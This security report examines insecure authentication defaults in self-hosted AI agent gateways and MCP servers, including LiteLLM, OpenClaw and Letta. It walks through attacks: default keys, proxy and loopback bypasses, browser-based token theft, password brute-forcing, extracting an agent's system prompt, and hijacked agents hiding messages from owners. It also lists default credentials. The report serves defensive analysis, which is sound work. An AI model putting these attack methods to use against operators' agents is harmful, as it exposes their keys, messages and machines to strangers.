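LiteLLM relays requests from an organisation's programs to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It stores the organisation's keys for those providers, enforces budgets and can connect programs to MCP servers. A master key gives access to its administrative functions. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the cloud security company Wiz that covered 3,074 LiteLLM installations on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key, "sk-1234", or required no key.

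With the default key, authentication is on, and the server checks that the caller's key matches the stored one before letting the caller in. But anyone can look up the default key, so a match doesn't identify the caller. In practice, these installations were as open as the ones with no key, and Wiz's figure does not separate the two groups.

LiteLLM also gave every caller the role PROXY_ADMIN when the operator had not configured authentication. A cautious design would have given unidentified callers the lowest user role, or none. LiteLLM has since fixed the problem.

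LiteLLM lets administrators submit Python code as a "guardrail", a check on the requests that pass through it. Wiz found that an administrator could use this feature to run any code on the server with root rights (CVE-2026-59821). An attacker would first have needed an administrator's key on a properly locked installation, but anyone could take over the roughly 295 servers that were not properly locked.

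An operator who installs every update but keeps "sk-1234" still leaves strangers a way into the cloud account LiteLLM runs in. Administrators can also have LiteLLM forward requests to any address, which Shriki found could expose that account's credentials. LiteLLM still permits this because it does not count as a vulnerability when only administrators can do it.

Wiz also found a flaw that even a long, random master key did not prevent. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint had a separate login check, which accepted both LiteLLM keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub. When a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the code treated it as a token for an outside service and opened a session anyway. Even the single letter "a" worked as a token. The caller could then use any MCP tool the operator had made available to all users, with any arguments. Wiz confirmed the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, on hundreds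 of public installations and saw attackers use it against its decoy servers. CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue. Unlike the default key, this was a bug in the code that operators could not have avoided by choosing better settings.

### One token for everything

OpenClaw has stricter rules about the secret. Its gateway will not start if the token is blank, is the word "undefined" or "null" (which a faulty script can insert when a value is missing), or is a placeholder from published instructions. A similar rule in LiteLLM would have stopped it from running with "sk-1234". OpenClaw's security audit also warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

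OpenClaw's web API, though, hardly distinguishes between callers once they have presented the token. Its documentation describes bearer-token access as "effectively all-or-nothing operator access". Suppose a small company wants a page on its internal website to send questions to the agent. The page needs only the chat endpoint, but OpenClaw has no chat-only token, so the page's token can also administer the gateway, approve actions, pair new devices and call tools directly. A request may name a narrower set of permissions, but for a shared token the gateway ignores this and restores the full set. Anyone who breaks into the website and copies the token therefore gains operator access to the agent.

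This is authentication without authorization. The gateway can check whether a caller holds the token, but it has no basis for giving the website fewer rights than the owner. It also cannot distinguish between two holders of the same token, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who gave an instruction. To withdraw one person's access, the operator has to replace the token and update every remaining client.

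OpenClaw can separate users in its "trusted-proxy" mode, where a reverse proxy checks each person's identity and passes it to the gateway. The gateway then applies any narrower permissions listed in the request. A request that lists none still receives the normal full set, so the operator has to configure the limits. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust one another.

This design is reasonable for a personal agent, which has only one user, but it suits a shared team agent badly. PraisonAI's generated server has a similar limit when authentication is on, because it checks every request against a single token. It has two endpoints, though, so there is much less access to divide among users.

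### The argument for leaving it off in development

Langflow's warning that automatic login is for development environments reflects a view that many programmers share: a tool on one's own laptop should just start. The warning does not give the reasoning, but the argument needs roughly four premises:

1. During development, only the developer can reach the server.
2. A login would cost time and put off newcomers without protecting anything.
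3. A test installation contains little that is worth taking.
4. The operator will turn authentication on before opening the server to other people.

PraisonAI's legacy server listened on all interfaces when launched directly, so connections were not limited to the developer. The framework's newer "serve agents" command binds to loopback, which makes it much more reasonable to assume that only the developer can connect. Before version 1.10.1, even a loopback bind was not enough to protect Langflow. Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading another server's responses, but Langflow's default settings relaxed this protection for every website. IBM warned that a page the developer visited could therefore steal a superuser token.

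A beginner who has to find a login token before seeing the first screen may well give up, which matters to a project competing for users. But the software can handle most of the authentication setup. OpenClaw's setup generates a token by default, even for a gateway on loopback, and local programs have to use it. OpenClaw's popularity suggests that this has not kept many people away, though its users may be more patient than most.

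For agents, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that a test installation holds little of value. Developers can test an ordinary web application with invented customer records, but an agent under development usually needs a real key for a model provider. PraisonAI's generated server ran with those keys in its environment. In Langflow, a stranger with a superuser session could run commands on the machine. The claim does hold for some PraisonAI workflows, such as one that rewrites a fixed text with a cheap model, but the framework's developers cannot know in advance which kind of workflow an operator will build.

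The LiteLLM scan gives some support to both sides on whether operators turn authentication on in time. About 90% of the public installations rejected the default key and required another, so most operators had changed the setting. But the argument assumes that all operators do this before putting an installation on the public internet, and about one in ten had not, which is a high failure rate for software that stores an organisation's keys.

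Some operators may not have known there was anything to change. PraisonAI's deploy command printed no warning, and the name "deploy" does not suggest local development. Such mistakes are also hard to notice later. Clark points out that a stranger's request looks the same as a legitimate one in PraisonAI's logs.

The argument supports, at most, making authentication optional on a developer's own machine. Clark calls the disabled default a known bad practice but accepts an API without a token if development really requires it and the API listens only on loopback or a private network. A developer can make that choice for a particular server, but it does not justify a default that stays in place when the same software moves to a rented machine. Since version 1.13.0, Langflow has required users to turn on automatic login themselves if they want it.

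## Why a connection from the same machine is not proof of a trusted user

The argument for leaving authentication off during development is that only the machine's owner can connect over loopback, so a password would protect nothing. For example, Clauster's *Networking*, the documentation of a program with a web dashboard, says that a loopback bind "never requires auth" because the dashboard is "only reachable from the machine itself".

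A server recognises a local connection by its source address. A loopback address is good evidence that a program on the same machine opened the connection, because operating systems normally drop outside packets that carry one. But it doesn't identify the person behind the request. The program may be passing on a stranger's request, as reverse proxies and browsers routinely do. It may also be someone else's program, and few people can vouch for everything running on their computer.

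### How a reverse proxy makes outsiders look local

An operator with a gateway on a rented server might keep it on loopback and put nginx, a common reverse proxy, in front of it to provide HTTPS. When a remote visitor connects to nginx, nginx forwards the request over a second connection to 127.0.0.1:18789, which reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1. The gateway gets the visitor's real address only if nginx writes it into a header such as X-Forwarded-For and the gateway reads that header.

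This problem became public when Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, discovered exposed OpenClaw control panels. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) dates the discovery to January 25. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, which reproduces MITRE's case record, says O'Reilly searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, for the title of the panel's web page. Configuration files on various panels contained plain-text Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for attaching a new device to a Signal account. O'Reilly also asked an agent to print the file containing its system prompt, and it did.

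An attacker could have used the same tokens to download private message histories or write to the owner's contacts. PromptRiskDB lists these as possible uses, not as things O'Reilly did. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that an intruder who controls the agent can also hide messages or change responses before the owner reads them.

Bitdefender, an antivirus company, attributed the exposure to a common misconfiguration involving localhost trust and reverse proxies. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traced the code changes and found two separate faults, which the developers fixed on January 26. The gateway turned authentication off if the operator had set neither a token nor a password, and it treated every connection from a proxy on the same machine as local.

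Before the proxy fix, the gateway could mistake a connection through an unlisted proxy for one from the same machine, which could let a stranger bypass authentication and have their device approved automatically (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*). Bypassing authentication seems to have also required authentication to be off, since the patch rejects connections from an unlisted proxy in that case and its test removes the token before connecting. If the operator had set a token, the address mistake apparently affected only device approval. Fogel and Cohen therefore probably overstate the proxy fault when they write that proxied connections "bypass auth entirely".

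The proxy fault is still the most likely explanation for the panels that were open without a password. OpenClaw already blocked binding beyond loopback without authentication, so an operator could not easily have exposed such a panel to the internet by changing the bind setting, but could have done it accidentally by putting a proxy in front of a loopback gateway. The fault doesn't explain all of the hundreds of panels, because a search by page title also finds panels that require a password, and Bitdefender notes that many were properly secured.

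The operators of the open panels put an ordinary proxy in front of a program that shipped without a password, and the program then treated anyone on the internet who connected through it as the owner. "Misconfiguration" is a harsh word for what the operators did, because the exposure came from an insecure default combined with a vulnerability. Fogel and Cohen also found that a caller who got in could retrieve the configuration, including all its secrets, because the developers had assumed that anyone past the login was trusted. By late February, the gateway was removing the secrets before returning the configuration.

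After the fix, the gateway no longer treated a connection as local if it carried a forwarding header from a proxy the operator had not listed. This check depends on the proxy adding the header. Nginx adds it only if the operator configures it to, and a simple forwarder that copies bytes never does, so connections without the header could still look local.

The same assumption remained elsewhere in the code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an advisory published three weeks later, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's link to BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessages. The link accepted any request from loopback without checking the password the operator had set. If OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, a stranger could therefore send messages to the agent.

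### How a web page reaches a local port

A browser downloads code from the sites its user visits and runs it on the user's machine. It restricts that code according to the page's origin, meaning the protocol, host name and port the page came from. The same-origin policy, which Langflow's defaults relaxed, stops a page from reading another origin's responses unless the other server permits it. But the browser may still send the request, which can do damage by itself if it reaches a local server that runs commands.

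WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw's control panel uses, are exempt from this policy. Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that a page on any site can open a WebSocket to 127.0.0.1, then send and read data. The browser attaches an Origin header that names the page's site but leaves the server to check it. In February 2026, Chrome and Edge opened such connections without asking the user, and so did Firefox in most configurations. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSockets from encrypted pages, even to loopback.

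DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin policy by changing the address a domain name points to. The victim's browser first loads a page from a domain the attacker controls. The attacker then points that domain at 127.0.0.1, so the page's next requests go to the victim's own machine. Because the name has not changed, the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read the responses. A server can detect this by checking the Host header, which contains the name the browser used for the request. In a normal local request, that name is "localhost" or a loopback address, while in a rebound request it is the attacker's domain.

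MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, includes a local proxy that runs a command to start the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted such commands without authentication. Researchers at the security company Oligo showed that a web page could take control of the developer's machine by sending one. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The fix, released in June 2025, added a session token and a check on where requests came from.

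Nhost, which provides ready-made back ends for apps, made much the same mistake in the MCP server of its command-line tool (CVE-2026-34200). When a developer set the server to listen on a network port, it required no login and did not properly restrict requests from other websites. A malicious page could therefore use the server's tools with the developer's credentials.

### Two OpenClaw flaws that are easily confused

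Researchers published two browser attacks on OpenClaw in February 2026, and later accounts confuse them. An article republished on longform.social, for example, uses the later attack's nickname, ClawJacked, but gives the earlier one's number, CVE-2026-25253.

CVE-2026-25253 is a vulnerability that leaks the gateway's token. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains that the control panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the stored token. A crafted link could therefore send the owner's token to an attacker's server. An attacker normally cannot use a stolen token on a loopback gateway from outside the machine, but the discoverer's account, depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), describes a second flaw that got around this limit. The gateway did not check the Origin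 header, so the attacker's page could connect to it through the victim's browser.

The stolen token gave an attacker full operator rights, including the right to turn off approval prompts and move commands out of the sandbox. A single visit to a malicious page could let the attacker run commands on the computer. Version 2026.1.29 stopped the automatic leak by requiring the user to confirm a new gateway address, and later updates added origin checks.

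Oasis Security, the security company where Luz is research lead, disclosed ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) on February 26. Kodem's *CVE-2026-32025* reproduces the project's advisory, which credits the user "luz-oasis" with the report. In this attack, the attacker's page has to guess the gateway's password. By this time the gateway checked origins, but only for clients that identified themselves as the control panel or the web chat, so a page could avoid the check by claiming to be something else.

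The gateway normally allowed ten password attempts a minute, but attempts from loopback did not count toward this limit. Luz reached over 300 attempts a second in the lab, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. After a correct guess, the gateway accepted the page as a new device without asking the owner, because the connection came from the same machine.

| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
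|---|---|---|
| How the attacker gets the secret | The control panel sends it to the attacker's server | A web page guesses it |
| Whether a long random secret helps | No | Yes |
| Whether a loopback bind helps | No | No |
| Fixed in OpenClaw version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

ClawJacked lets a website take over an OpenClaw gateway only if the gateway is in password mode and the password is guessable, which is why the project's advisory calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) overstates its reach by presenting it as a way for any website to take over a gateway "running exactly as documented". At 300 guesses a second, an attacker has no practical chance of finding the long random token that OpenClaw's setup generates. The earlier flaw was worse for most users because it worked however strong the token was. The developers fixed ClawJacked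 within a day of the report.

### Other programs and users on the machine

All user accounts on a computer share its loopback interface, so one student's program on a university server can connect to another student's gateway, even though file permissions keep the students out of each other's folders. A malicious package that a developer installs can also connect to a gateway on the same machine.

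A token keeps out the other student, who can't read the file where it is stored. It does much less against malicious software running under the owner's account, which can usually read the gateway's configuration file. Defending the agent against a program that already has the owner's full access is mostly pointless. It is still useful to defend against a sandboxed program, which may be able to use the network without being able to read the owner's files. The agent may also have access that the program lacks, such as the camera of a paired phone.

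OpenClaw also trusted loopback addresses too much when it made the connection itself. GitLab's July advisory *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a feature that could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. A malicious message might have influenced that choice, and another program listening at the address could have collected the credentials.

### What the remedies leave open

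Checking the Origin header works against web pages because the browser sets the header and the page's code cannot change it. Any other program can set it to any value or omit it, as command-line tools normally do. OpenClaw therefore used to exempt clients other than its web pages from the check. Since the ClawJacked fix, the gateway has checked the origin of every direct browser connection, regardless of the client type it declares.

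According to the firewall maker SonicWall, the origin check that OpenClaw added after CVE-2026-25253 rejected a missing or invalid origin. It accepted an origin that matched the Host header, or one where both the origin and the request were loopback. Comparing the Origin and Host headers does not stop DNS rebinding, because both contain the attacker's domain in that attack. The server has to compare them with names it already knows. OpenClaw now requires a configured origin for control panels that are reachable from other machines, although an operator can still fall back on the Host header through a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

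Accepting loopback origins also admits pages served by other programs on the same machine, such as a website that a developer is testing. Requiring a token from local callers protects against these pages, as well as most proxies and other users' programs. But software can leak a stored token, and people choose guessable passwords. The two browser attacks exploited these weaknesses.

The gateway accepts a visitor's address only from machines on its list of trusted proxies. The proxy must overwrite any X-Forwarded-For header it receives, because if it only adds to the header, a stranger can put a false address in it. A proxy on the same machine is a harder case. OpenClaw's January documentation told operators to list 127.0.0.1 for such a proxy, but every other local program connects from that address too.

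In OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode, the proxy tells the gateway which user is connecting. This mode was vulnerable because any local program could impersonate the proxy and name any user. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, version 2026.5.18 rejects identity headers from loopback unless the operator explicitly allows them. Operators who allow them should also require a header that only the proxy can produce, such as a signed statement.

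With pairing, a new browser or phone creates its own cryptographic key, and the owner approves the device once. The private key never leaves the device, so someone who copies the token still needs approval for their own device. ClawJacked bypassed this step because the gateway approved local devices automatically. An intruder who already has operator rights can also approve more devices, and may keep access through them after the owner changes the password.

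### The local exemptions OpenClaw keeps

OpenClaw's current rules are much stricter about what counts as local. With token or password authentication, the gateway refuses requests from a proxy on the same machine unless the operator has listed that proxy. The exceptions are requests to some plugin addresses that have their own checks. A program that connects through the machine's VPN address counts as remote, even if it runs on the same machine.

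New devices that connect directly over loopback still get automatic approval. The command-line tool, desktop app and control panel all connect this way, and the owner would find it a nuisance to confirm each one. The exemption is reasonable while the gateway also requires a token, but because of it, pairing adds little protection against a local program that has obtained the token.

OpenClaw also does not lock out loopback callers after failed logins, because any program on the machine could then keep the owner out by sending wrong passwords. Instead, the gateway delays its response to each failure. The project acknowledges that this does not stop an attacker who opens many connections at once, because the gateway checks the password before the delay begins. Failed logins from web pages do lead to a lockout, but the gateway applies it separately to each origin so that a malicious page cannot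 lock out the owner's control panel.

The gateway can also waive the token for users who reach the control panel through Tailscale Serve, which makes a local program available to members of a VPN. It first confirms their identity with the Tailscale service on the machine. OpenClaw warns that the exemption assumes a trustworthy host, and advises operators to turn it off if untrusted code may run there. Requiring a token then helps only if the token is hard to guess, because a local program can keep guessing without being locked out.

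## Container files, templates and tutorials as a second set of defaults

Operators rarely choose an agent's settings one by one, because it is easier to copy a command from a guide, start the project's Compose file (a list of containers to run, with their ports and settings) or press a deploy button on a hosting company's website. Any of these can override a safe value in the source code, as OpenClaw's Compose file does with the loopback bind, or carry a value that was harmless on a laptop over to a public server. In both cases, someone who reviews only the source code will miss the setting that matters, which is in the copied file.

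### One password check, from the code to the tutorials

Letta, formerly MemGPT, is an open-source server for agents that keep their memory between conversations. It does not check passwords unless the operator sets the variable SECURE to "true". According to *Letta Deployment and Production*, a third-party tutorial from Agents Cookbook, the server listens on localhost by default when started from the command line. This setup, with no login and no access from other machines, is common in development.

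As of July 2026, the first command in Letta's Docker guide started the image with `-p 8283:8283` and the reader's OpenAI key. This command makes Docker publish the port on every address of the host and leaves the password check off.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-77936* (2026), a vulnerability record from October, states that Letta's Compose file never enables the authentication check in versions up to 0.16.8, so the whole API is open. A stranger can send Python code to an endpoint that runs tools, or manage the server's user accounts. The file also publishes the port of Letta's PostgreSQL database, which has a default superuser login. A PostgreSQL superuser can run operating-system commands through COPY PROGRAM. The record rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

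Turning on Letta's password would fix only part of this problem, because the database has its own login. The operator would also have to change the database password or stop publishing the database's port. Letta may never release a corrected file, since it had stopped maintaining the Docker image by July and now directs users to other ways of running the software.

Letta's template for the hosting service Railway turns on the password check but sets the default password to "password", which the operator can change during or after deployment. Railway's *Deploy letta* shows that the template gives each server a public web address and had been deployed 332 times by August 2026. That figure doesn't show how many of the servers are still running or how many operators kept the default password.

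Two other Railway templates, both titled *Deploy Letta*, start the same image more safely without changing Letta's code. One advertises memory "that survives redeploys", and the other has a separate database. Both turn on the password check and generate a new password for each deployment. The first template's page explains that anyone who finds an open Letta server can read its agents' memories and run up the owner's model bill.

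The Agents Cookbook tutorial probably produces an open server whose owner believes it has a password. It runs the server on 0.0.0.0 in a container and has the reader put a password in a variable named LETTA_SERVER_PASS. Letta's guide uses SECURE and LETTA_SERVER_PASSWORD instead, and programs usually ignore variables they don't recognise. The tutorial's test requests include the password, and an open server would accept them anyway, so the reader would have to send a request without the password to discover the problem.

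### Secrets that anyone can read

A Compose file can also enable authentication but give every installation the same credentials. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108753* (2026) describes this fault in agnai, an open-source program for chatting with AI characters. Up to version 1.0.555, its self-hosting Compose file sets a fixed administrator password and signing secret.

The signing secret is a worse default than the administrator password. After a login, agnai gives the user a JWT, a signed statement of who they are, and accepts later requests that carry a valid one. Anyone who knows the secret can sign a JWT that identifies them as an administrator, then impersonate users, reset passwords and change the server's configuration. The server is still open to this attack if the operator replaces only the administrator password.

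The default Compose file of DB-GPT, a framework for agents that work with databases, also contained fixed credentials in versions up to 0.8.2 (OffSeq's *CVE-2026-77933* (2026)). GitLab lists the same kind of fault outside agent frameworks, in NocoBase, a tool for building business applications. NocoBase installations were vulnerable if they kept the signing secret from the default Docker configuration.

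Projects often supply a .env.example file, which the operator copies and fills in. Before version 1.0.2, MCP Context Forge, a gateway for MCP servers, had a known signing key both in that file and in its source code (GCVE's *CWE-798*). If an operator copied the file without changing the key, or left the setting out, the gateway used the known key and a stranger could forge an administrator's token.

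PraisonAI Platform had a check for an unchanged signing secret, but its default environment setting disabled the check. The secret was "dev-secret-change-me" unless the operator supplied another. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-47410*, the program tested for that value only when the environment was set to something other than "dev", which was the default. An operator who forgot to set the secret would very likely have forgotten to set the environment too. Version 0.1.4 fixed the flaw.

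Values like these reach live servers. Wiz's scan found exposed LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example key "sk-1234" (The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026)). The scan doesn't show which document each operator copied the key from, or whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the set-up file.

### Quick-start guides and templates compared

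The table below compares twelve guides and templates for agents and MCP servers. Seven come from the projects or companies that make or host the software, and the remaining five come from other publishers or unidentified template makers.

Letta's *Self-hosting*, a quick start for its coding agent, repeats the command that publishes the port without a password. An earlier version of Letta's Docker guide put passwords under the heading "advanced". The July 2026 version recommends a password for production, which it defines as a server with untrusted users. To apply that definition, readers need to know who can connect. A beginner on a rented server may believe that nobody else has the address and that they are therefore the only user.

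In November 2025, Letta's guide to remote hosting told readers with a public address that they "will likely want" a password. Cameron gave the bluntest advice on the project's forum, writing in *Self-hosters* that running Letta without authentication "is asking for trouble". Someone who followed only the quick start would not have seen that warning.

E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, has an OpenClaw quick start that binds the gateway to 0.0.0.0 because E2B's proxy needs to reach it. If the reader has not set a token, the script uses "my-gateway-token". It also turns off approval of new devices, so the token is the only barrier. A comment in the script labels these settings insecure, and the guide ends with commands for restoring device approval "after initial testing". The sample sandbox's one-hour time limit reduces the risk. OpenClaw rejects a list of placeholder tokens from published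 instructions, but the list must be updated whenever a guide introduces a new one.

Vultr, a hosting company, took more care with Hermes Agent, another open-source agent. Its guide, *How to Deploy Hermes Agent*, adds a reverse proxy with HTTPS and a password to the project's own Docker instructions. The quick start for AlexClaw, a smaller agent project, lists an administrator password among the values the reader must set before the first start. Mem0, which makes memory software for agents, now turns authentication on by default, and its server will not start without a signing secret.

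Both MCP examples connect agents to Letta. Glama's *Letta MCP Server Railway Edition* describes a one-click installation that asks only for the reader's Letta API key. The key lets the MCP server log in to Letta but does not authenticate the MCP server's callers. The other example, also listed on Glama, is a Compose file that publishes port 6507 "for testing" and accepts requests from every website "for development". It also sets Docker to restart the server whenever it stops unexpectedly, which suits a permanent service better than a test.

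| Guide or template | Where callers can connect | Password for callers | Warning beside the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta, Docker guide | Every address of the host | None in the first command | None; a later section covers production |
| Letta, coding agent quick start | Every address of the host | None | None |
| Letta, Railway guide | Public web address | "password" | Mentions that the reader can change it |
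| Railway, template with durable memory | Public web address | Generated for each deployment | Explains the risk |
| Railway, template with separate database | Public web address | Generated for each deployment | None |
| Agents Cookbook, Letta | Every address of the host | Set under a name Letta does not document | None |
| E2B, OpenClaw | Public web address | "my-gateway-token" unless the reader sets one | Labels the settings insecure |
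| Vultr, Hermes Agent | Public web address | Chosen by the reader | Asks for a strong password |
| AlexClaw | Port 5001 on the host | Chosen by the reader | Marks the password as required |
| Mem0 | Ports 8888 and 3000 on the host | Required by default | Explains how to opt out |
| Glama, Letta MCP server on Railway | Public web address | None in the steps | None |
| Glama, Letta MCP server in a container | Every address of the host | None among the server's settings | Comment describes the port as for testing |

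At least ten of the twelve make the service reachable from other machines unless a firewall blocks access. Only five give each installation its own password or require one. The others don't authenticate callers or use a password printed in the guide, except the Agents Cookbook, which probably sets no password.

These proportions don't describe tutorials in general, because the sample is small, leans heavily towards Letta and contains no official MCP quick start. The comparison also relies on the written instructions, without testing the servers they produce. Still, it shows that two guides for the same software can lead to opposite results.

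Some authors misunderstand their own files. In a public Letta set-up on the code-hosting site Tangled, a comment says the ports are exposed "to localhost", but the line below is "8283:8283", which lacks the loopback address needed to restrict access to the local machine.

Future AGI's *Docker Compose* gives instructions for running a set of 21 services. The main Compose file safely keeps the databases on loopback. The optional file for developers moves them to 0.0.0.0 so that tools on the host can reach them. Those tools could already connect through loopback, so the change needlessly exposes the databases on all of the host's network interfaces.

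### What public configuration files show

Configuration files that operators have published give some idea of what people did after reading the guides. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected every copy of openclaw.json, OpenClaw's main configuration file, that GitHub's public index returned on April 27, 2026. They found 104 files in 88 repositories, and had 82 left after removing duplicates and files that their program could not read. Some were templates, some were backups of configurations that people had run, and 14 belonged to what the researchers classed as active deployments.

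| Kind of file | Files | Gateway authentication set | Command restrictions set | Sandbox set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 36 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All parsed files, including other templates | 82 | 51 | 3 | 0 |

Only 2 of the 14 deployment files contain an authentication setting, but the other 12 do not necessarily belong to open gateways. The operator may have supplied the token elsewhere, or OpenClaw's default may apply. E2B's quick start, for example, passes the token on the command line, so the configuration file it produces would contain no authentication mode even though the gateway requires a token. People who put a deployment file on GitHub have a good reason to keep the token out of it, which may explain much of the gap between deployments and backups. The researchers read the files but did not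 connect to the gateways, so some of the 12 may have been open.

The opposite error is also possible, because the survey did not grade the strength of tokens, and a file that turns authentication on may contain one as weak as "my-gateway-token".

The sandbox result is stronger evidence because OpenClaw runs commands on the host unless the operator chooses otherwise, so a missing setting usually means there is no sandbox. But the survey looked for only one setting and would have missed a sandbox configured under another name or outside the file. It also covered only 14 deployment files. Even if these were a random sample of deployments, which they were not, a 95% confidence interval for the share that set authentication would run from about 2% to 43%.

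Zhang and colleagues also examined 393 templates for SOUL.md, the text file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality, and found that 55% contain no security instructions. They treat this as a way templates spread insecure defaults. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the two collections contain no openclaw.json files. Someone who copies a personality from them still gets the network and login settings from OpenClaw or another guide.

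Public MCP configuration files also don't reliably show whether a remote server requires authentication. They configure the agent's side of the connection, and a server can ask the user to sign in when the agent first connects, which need not leave anything in the file. *We Scanned 463 Public MCP Configs*, an August 2026 report by the consultancy DSE Experts, found that 109 of 163 remote servers had no authentication declared in the files. Its headline, that two thirds of remote servers have "no auth", overstates this finding.

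DSE Experts corrected their count of leaked credentials from 145 to 27. Of the 145 found in their first scan, 107 were placeholders such as "YOUR KEY GOES HERE", and others were references to secrets stored elsewhere. A program that reads configuration files can easily count such entries as leaks, even when the operator has handled credentials carefully.

### Whether the operator is to blame

Developers and security companies often describe an exposed agent as the operator's misconfiguration. This is fair if the software was safe by default, someone warned the operator about the change that exposed it, and a safe installation would have taken about as much effort as the unsafe one.

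OpenClaw meets the first condition when someone installs a current version directly on a computer, because the gateway starts on loopback and the setup generates a token. An operator who then turns authentication off on a public server is solely responsible for the exposure. Letta's and agnai's Compose files do not meet the condition. The projects supplied these files for operators to run, and the files created the exposure without any configuration by the operator, so it would be odd to call this a misconfiguration.

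A Compose file works as a starting point only for readers who know what to look for. In October 2024, Letta's guide invited readers to "view and modify" the file before starting it. But the file that OffSeq's record describes omitted the password setting, so a reader could have checked every line without learning that the setting existed.

Warnings about these defaults vary in clarity and may not always work. E2B gives a very clear one by putting the word "insecure" in the script that users are about to run. Letta's users already have a working server before they reach the relevant section, and they then have to recognise that it applies to them. The Agents Cookbook has no warning and offers some false reassurance. Whoever wrote the Tangled file thought its ports were local, so they would probably have ignored any warning about public ports.

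The case against operators looks strongest when protection takes little effort. Adding "-e SECURE=true" to Letta's Docker command turns on the password check, and the server generates a password if the operator doesn't choose one. AgentPort, another self-hosted program, creates its own signing secret on first start, so the operator doesn't have to. Other protections take more time. One OpenClaw user in Zhang and colleagues' survey reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and loosened the setting.

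But because a password is so easy to add, the people who publish the files are at least as responsible as operators for its absence. If one extra line protects the server, Letta could have included it in its first command, and everyone who copied that command would have had a password. Operators can't choose to add a line they don't know about. Mem0, by contrast, turns authentication on by default, and a developer who wants an open server on their own machine has to set AUTH_DISABLED=true.

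Most of the responsibility for exposures like Letta's and agnai's therefore belongs to whoever published the file. Operators share some of it, and more when they hold other people's data. Before relying on a template, a company that gives an agent access to customer records should test whether its server accepts requests without a password from outside its network. It is much less reasonable to expect this of someone who pressed a deploy button to try out a personal assistant.

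## How many systems are exposed, and what the counts measure

An operator can check whether a server is open by sending it a request from another network. Security companies scan the whole internet in a similar way. Their 2026 figures for exposed OpenClaw installations range from about 17,000 to over 300,000, and a public list has a stated total of more than 600,000. Much of the difference comes from what they counted.

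### How a scan recognises a product

A scanner tries to connect to a port on each of the roughly four billion IPv4 addresses. If a machine accepts the connection, the scanner requests its home page or sends another short message, and stores the reply. Analysts then search the stored replies for a fingerprint, a feature found only in one product's replies.

The simplest way to identify an OpenClaw control panel is by its web page title, which is "OpenClaw Control", or "Clawdbot Control" or "Moltbot Control" in older versions. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys, which sells internet scan data, found 21,639 panels by title on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. It searched only for the two older titles, so it missed any panel that already had the new one.

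For *Beyond the Hype*, SecurityScorecard also checked the favicon, the small icon that a browser shows on a tab. The scanner downloads the icon and computes a hash, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes. SecurityScorecard therefore kept separate hashes for different versions of OpenClaw's icon. A match with one of them shows that the server is sending that icon, whatever the page's title.

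An MCP server often has no web page to identify it by, so Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* uses a probe that sends an MCP request. Only a program that implements MCP can reply correctly. The probe then requests a list of the server's tools, without running any of them.

The choice of fingerprint can greatly change the count. In early February, the scanning company Hunt.io searched a single database using several fingerprints for *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). Page titles gave 17,590 matches, hashes of the response headers 8,260, hashes of the page itself about 6,800, and encryption certificates 189. Hunt.io ran the title search on every port but the others only on ports 18789 and 18791. This difference in ports explains most of the gap between the title and header counts, because more than half of the title matches were on other ports, mainly the standard web ports 80 and 443.

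Scan speed also affects the count when people install and delete a program within days. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, writes that the main scanner of the security-rating company Bitsight covers hundreds of ports and found only about 350 OpenClaw instances on January 27. Bitsight then built a probe for port 18789 alone, which could scan the whole internet in a few hours, and ran it every day until February 8.

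### Five quantities that reports call exposure

Reports about exposed agents mix up at least five quantities:

1. Matches are stored replies that fit a product's fingerprint.
2. Exposed instances are installations that answer connections from the public internet, whether or not they then demand a password.
3. Open instances let a caller use the agent or its tools without a password.
4. Vulnerable instances run a version with a known flaw.
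5. Abused instances are installations that a stranger has used without permission.

A recent scan gives a fair idea of how many instances are exposed. Finding out whether an instance is open requires trying to use it, which many researchers won't do on somebody else's machine. Bitsight, for instance, tested attacks only on its own installation. Researchers also can't work out how many instances are open from how many run old versions, because an up-to-date gateway can be open and an old one can have a strong password. Scans can't measure abuse either, because its traces are in logs and stolen accounts.

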